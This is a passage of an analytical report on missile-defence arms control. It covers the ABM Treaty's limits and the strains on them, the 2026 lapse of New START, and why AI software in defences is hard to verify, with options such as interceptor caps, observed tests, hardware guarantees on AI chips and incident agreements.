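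To exploit the window, the owner would have to know it was open. The US Navy could check how well it tracked Soviet submarines by following them, but nobody could confirm that an update to a missile defence had doubled its success rate against real warheads and decoys. The owner would also need confidence in its attack on the rival's arsenal. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the plan. Lalwani asked whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

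But the rival might act on a window that did not exist. It could put its forces on high alert because of rumours about an update, or because the owner's leaders had boasted about one. Secrecy about test results makes this more likely.

### No first strike so far

No state has launched a first strike because of a missile defence, although the American war plan of 1968 included attacks on the one around Moscow. This record offers only limited reassurance, because long-range missile defences have been in service for little more than half a century. If the risk of such a strike had been 1% a year throughout, the chance of seeing none would still have been better than even.

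For most of that time the defences were also far too small to threaten the main rival's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union and the United States had thousands of warheads, and neither kept more than 100 long-range interceptors in service for long. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how states would act if a defence might stop most of the warheads that survived a first strike.

China and North Korea provide a better test. In 2020 the United States had 44 interceptors defending its homeland, built with North Korea in mind. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of China's arsenal would have left it about 20 warheads, fewer than the number of interceptors. Both countries had reason to doubt that they could retaliate, but neither attacked, and both responded by building and protecting more weapons.

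## What did the ABM Treaty's limits achieve, and could AI defences be limited?

If doubt about a defence leads rivals to build more weapons, governments can try to limit the defence. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It kept both countries' missile defences small for 30 years, although neither government knew exactly how well the other's defences worked.

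### What the treaty limited

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned any defence covering a whole country. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974) cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. The American site opened in April 1975, but Congress would not pay for more work on it, and it closed in February 1976, before the protocol took effect in May.

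Other clauses stopped either side from getting more out of its 100 launchers. They banned launchers that could reload quickly or fire more than one interceptor at a time. The negotiators also agreed that no interceptor would carry several independently guided warheads. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, all of which would have been harder to count.

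Radars needed their own rules, because a country could build a nationwide network of them first and add the interceptors later. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, where they could detect an attack but would do little to defend the interior. The two governments also limited the "potential" of most other large, electronically steered radars to three million. As the Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon, they calculated potential by multiplying a radar's average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. An outsider could estimate power and area from photographs and intercepted signals, without knowing what the radar's computers could do.

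Air defences were harder to limit. American agencies had argued for years about whether the Soviet Tallinn system could stop missiles as well as aircraft. The treaty banned giving air defences that ability, which was hard to check from outside, and banned testing them "in an ABM mode", which was easier to detect. Either side could still have upgraded its air defences in secret, but it could not have tested them against long-range missiles without risking discovery.

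Each government used its own satellites and other sensors to check that the other complied. Both promised not to interfere with these sensors or deliberately hide anything from them, and they set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspicious activity. The treaty did not provide for inspectors.

These rules limited large objects that took years to build. The treaty expressly allowed modernisation, so either side could improve the computers in its permitted defence as much as it liked. Its opponent could still calculate the worst case, in which 100 perfect interceptors stopped 100 warheads. By contrast, McNamara had considered a Soviet defence with thousands of interceptors.

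### Where the rules came under strain

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood far inland and looked out across much of the Soviet Far East. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It admitted the violation in 1989 and then tore the radar down, as Baklitskiy and colleagues recount. Because the treaty restricted where radars could be built, American analysts could spot the problem without knowing how well this one worked. The argument lasted six years partly because the exception for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose, which photographs could not show.

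In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based lasers for SDI, though not to deploy them. It interpreted the ban on testing defences in space as covering only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. It based this on the negotiators' definition of a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and on their agreement that the two sides would discuss how to limit systems based on "other physical principles" if any appeared.

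Critics replied that the word "currently" only introduced examples. In 1972 the Department of State had told Nixon that the treaty defined a missile defence by its function, which supports the critics. The Reagan administration said it would keep to the stricter reading in practice, but Soviet leaders could not be sure how long that would last. This helps explain why Gorbachev insisted at Reykjavik on confining SDI to the laboratory.

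The treaty did not define testing "in an ABM mode", and in the 1990s Russia worried that new American interceptors for shorter-range missiles might also work against ICBMs. The two governments began negotiating in 1993 and agreed in September 1997 on speed limits for these interceptors and their test targets. President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, where they faced strong opposition. In any case, speed limits would not have covered the better sensors that have since extended the reach of American ships' defences.

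The Clinton administration also considered a national defence with up to 250 interceptors, which the treaty did not permit. In June 2000 Clinton asked Putin to accept changes to the treaty, and Putin declined. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the danger from countries such as North Korea and Iran, and the treaty ended the following June.

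### Did the treaty slow the arms race?

Nuclear arsenals kept growing after the ABM Treaty limited defences in 1972, which suggests that fear of defences was not the main reason for building them. That year the Soviet Union had or was building launchers for about 2,360 long-range missiles, none of which yet carried multiple warheads that could be aimed at separate targets (MIRVs). By 1990 Soviet missiles carried 9,416 warheads and American missiles 8,210, under the counting rules of START, the arms reduction treaty signed in 1991.

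A separate agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The Department of State assured Nixon that this agreement would not prevent the United States from deploying its new MIRVed missiles. The American delegation also warned that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. No such agreement took effect in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

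*Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992), a Heritage Foundation paper, argues that neither country ever built its forces to keep the nuclear balance stable. Each wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war, match or surpass the other, and gain political influence. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads. The American record on MIRVs largely supports this account.

Savelyev wanted the United States and Russia to abandon the ABM Treaty. He expected missile defences to make a first strike riskier for the attacker. He thought neither side could respond by building enough missiles to overwhelm them, because it would cost too much and arms control agreements would forbid it. No agreement now limits American or Russian missiles, so his case is weaker than it was in 1992.

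The treaty did restrain defences, though. Soviet designers had wanted to place some of Moscow's new interceptors 600 to 800 kilometres from the city, where they could have stopped warheads much farther away. The treaty required them to be within 150 kilometres. It also gave Soviet planners a reason to keep most of their countermeasures to SDI in reserve, since the United States could not legally deploy SDI without leaving or changing the treaty.

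START, which cut each side to 4,900 warheads on long-range missiles, was also agreed while the ABM Treaty was in force. The end of the Cold War was probably a more important cause of those cuts than the treaty. Still, Gorbachev had refused deeper cuts at Reykjavik without limits on SDI, so he might not have accepted START if the United States had been free to deploy a large defence.

Both countries might have kept their defences small without a treaty. By the time negotiations began, the Soviet Union had more or less concluded that a nationwide defence was impossible, according to Baklitskiy and colleagues. Congress closed the North Dakota site even though the treaty allowed the United States to keep it. The limits satisfied the superpowers but did little to reassure Britain, which decided to develop Chevaline in the same year that the treaty capped Moscow's defences.

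### The end of New START and the talks of 2026

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each but did almost nothing to limit defences. Its only binding rule on defences was a ban on converting ICBM silos to hold interceptors. The two governments acknowledged in the preamble that offensive and defensive weapons were linked, and that the link would become more important as arsenals shrank.

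New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the United States and Russia worked on a replacement. Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The six months passed without talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

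American plans for missile defence have become one of the obstacles to arms control. In September Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor to New START, according to Izvestia's *Атомный разрыв* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

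The next day Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He added that it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, Kommersant reported. At the start of December the three countries were not negotiating limits on offensive weapons or defences.

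### Why software is harder to limit than interceptors

A new treaty could copy the 1972 rules for interceptors and radars, and add rules for satellites. It could not limit AI in the same way, because engineers can copy a trained model in minutes and install it in a missile defence without changing how the defence looks from orbit. The ABM Treaty would have allowed this as modernisation, and did not need to forbid it because it kept the number of interceptors so low. A treaty that tried to limit the software itself would need some way to inspect it.

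In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit their arms. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also show their government how to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also make the inspected state too vulnerable, both states will keep arming, even if a limit would leave both better off.

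Limits on missile silos are fairly easy to check, because counting silos tells a rival little about how to defeat the interceptors inside. Limits on a model that distinguishes warheads from decoys are much harder to check, because a rival that examined the model closely enough to judge it could also design decoys to fool it.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this argument to dual-use technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that limits are most difficult when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then need to look closely at many places, most of which contain secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI chips fit this description well, as do the laboratories that the Biological Weapons Convention covers.

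Governments could still reduce a rival's doubt in other ways, some of which would not require access to the software:

| Measure | What the rival would learn | What the owner would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on interceptors | The most warheads the defence could stop | Little beyond what satellites already show |
| Observed flight tests | Speeds, targets, hits and misses | Faults and clues about the sensors |
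| Restraint in public claims | Almost nothing it could check | Some power to deter weaker enemies |
| Guarantees built into AI chips | Whether software had changed or broken a rule | Little, unless the chips had a hidden flaw |
| A shared defence | How the system works in detail | Weaknesses the rival could exploit |
| An incident agreement | Whether the owner called an event an accident | Some details of how it uses AI |

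### Counting interceptors and watching tests

A cap on interceptors deals with software by assuming that it is perfect. Suppose again that a rival wants 50 warheads to land, and that each interceptor stops a different warhead. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on long-range missiles, and China's ICBMs can deliver about 400. The largest American defence that each could tolerate depends on how many of these would survive a first strike:

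| Share that survives | Most interceptors Russia could tolerate | Most interceptors China could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 150 |
| 25% | 350 | 50 |
| 10% | 110 | None |

The 44 American homeland interceptors fit within all of these limits except the last. They are also enough to fire four at each of ten North Korean warheads, so a cap could allow the defence the United States has said it wants. But no cap would reassure a Chinese planner who expected to lose nine-tenths of the arsenal. China would first have to protect its missiles better or build more of them.

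Counting interceptors has become harder since 1972, when both sides agreed to fixed launchers that held one interceptor each. The launchers on American warships can hold several kinds of missile, including cruise missiles, so satellite images cannot show how many contain interceptors. The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so a new treaty would have to count those instead of the rockets.

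Baklitskiy and colleagues propose a ban on interceptors in space. Savelyev doubted that anyone could verify such a ban, because a peaceful laser test might look like a weapons test and a weapon for attacking satellites might also work against missiles. Interceptors that ram missiles should be easier to monitor than lasers. On the Congressional Budget Office's assumptions, stopping each missile in a salvo would take hundreds of these interceptors. A few hidden among ordinary satellites would therefore hardly affect Russia's ability to retaliate, though they could still threaten Russian satellites. The main obstacle is that the United States would have to give up the most ambitious part of Golden Dome.

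Baklitskiy and colleagues also suggest that the United States and Russia let each other watch interceptor tests. Observers could measure an interceptor's speed and confirm what kind of target it had hit. Faking results, as the Pentagon planned to do in the early 1980s, would then be harder. But an observed success would not reassure a cautious rival, which wants to know the most the defence could do. The owner might also leave its best software out of the test.

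Banning certain tests could be more useful than observing them. If neither side tested an interceptor against ICBM-class targets, commanders would have less reason to trust it against them. The "ABM mode" rule worked this way. Better simulation weakens such a rule because engineers could improve the software without a detectable flight test, though the owner would still be unsure whether the simulations were right.

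A government can also avoid exaggerating what its defences can do. Baklitskiy and colleagues recommend that Washington and Moscow explain the extent and limits of their plans more clearly, which would require neither negotiations nor inspections. Russian and Chinese planners have good reason to discount American assurances but less reason to discount American boasts, which fit worst-case assumptions. Restraint would therefore help mainly by not giving them new reasons for alarm. It would be unpopular with officials who want Congress to fund the defence or North Korea to fear it.

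### Guarantees built into AI chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a technical way around the conflict between transparency and security. Each AI chip would have a small security processor beside it, inside a case that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor could issue signed statements about what the chip had done, such as how large a model it had trained, without disclosing the model or the data. It could also be set to block computations that broke an agreed rule.

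In a missile defence, a processor of this kind might confirm that the software had not changed since a certain date. The rival would know that nobody had improved the software since then, though not how good it was. The owner would have to announce each update or do without it, which could be dangerous in a war. At Dhahran in 1991, corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the old version failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

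Aarne and Petrie say that using their idea in military systems is "quite speculative". They ask how engineers could stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war began, and how another state could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. They suggest that rival countries design the processors together, or that each builds one and the device works only if the two agree.

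Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or otherwise closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would catch at least one of them 63% of the time. If there were only 50, the chance would fall to about 5%. That low chance might be acceptable for an agreement on training large models, which takes many chips, but a missile defence might need only a few dozen chips to run its software.

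Even perfect guarantees on the chips in a missile defence would not show what its owner was designing elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty on known threats to nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defence, would be fairly feasible without special chips, and cite the ABM Treaty. Inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out unforeseen threats. A country that was behind in AI might not want to wait for that, and might demand limits on AI development in general while it still had the military and economic power to bargain for them.

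### Sharing defences and explaining accidents

In June 1992 President George H. W. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to work towards a jointly controlled defence against missile attack. Russian officers would have learned how the system worked by helping to run it. The ABM Treaty was an obstacle because it banned the transfer of missile defences or their blueprints to other countries, and the plan came to nothing. Putin later offered to share data from Russian radars that faced Iran as a substitute for the Americans' planned defences in Europe, but the Americans wanted both.

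Countries that share a missile defence each learn its weaknesses, so sharing suits those that no longer expect to fight each other. Software patches and vaccines are easier to share because they can protect a rival without showing it how to defeat the owner's other defences.

Horowitz proposes a more modest agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between the two navies, and Horowitz judges that it slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. A similar agreement for AI would give governments a forum to discuss the systems they had deployed and explain accidents. If an automated defence mistook a space launch for an attack and fired at it, its owner would have an established way to tell the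 other side quickly.

The other side might not believe the explanation. Outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has, and it is particularly hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. The agreement would not reduce doubt about how well the defence works, but it could make a single mistake less likely to start a war.

Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks states might go further and agree never to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. States that doubt their ability to retaliate would be the least willing to accept such a ban, because they might want an automatic system in case an attack killed their leaders.

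Even modest exchanges carry a risk, because advice that makes a rival's AI less likely to cause an accident may also make it a better weapon. Horowitz would start with technology that improves safety without improving performance, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but says it remains unclear how to do this with AI.
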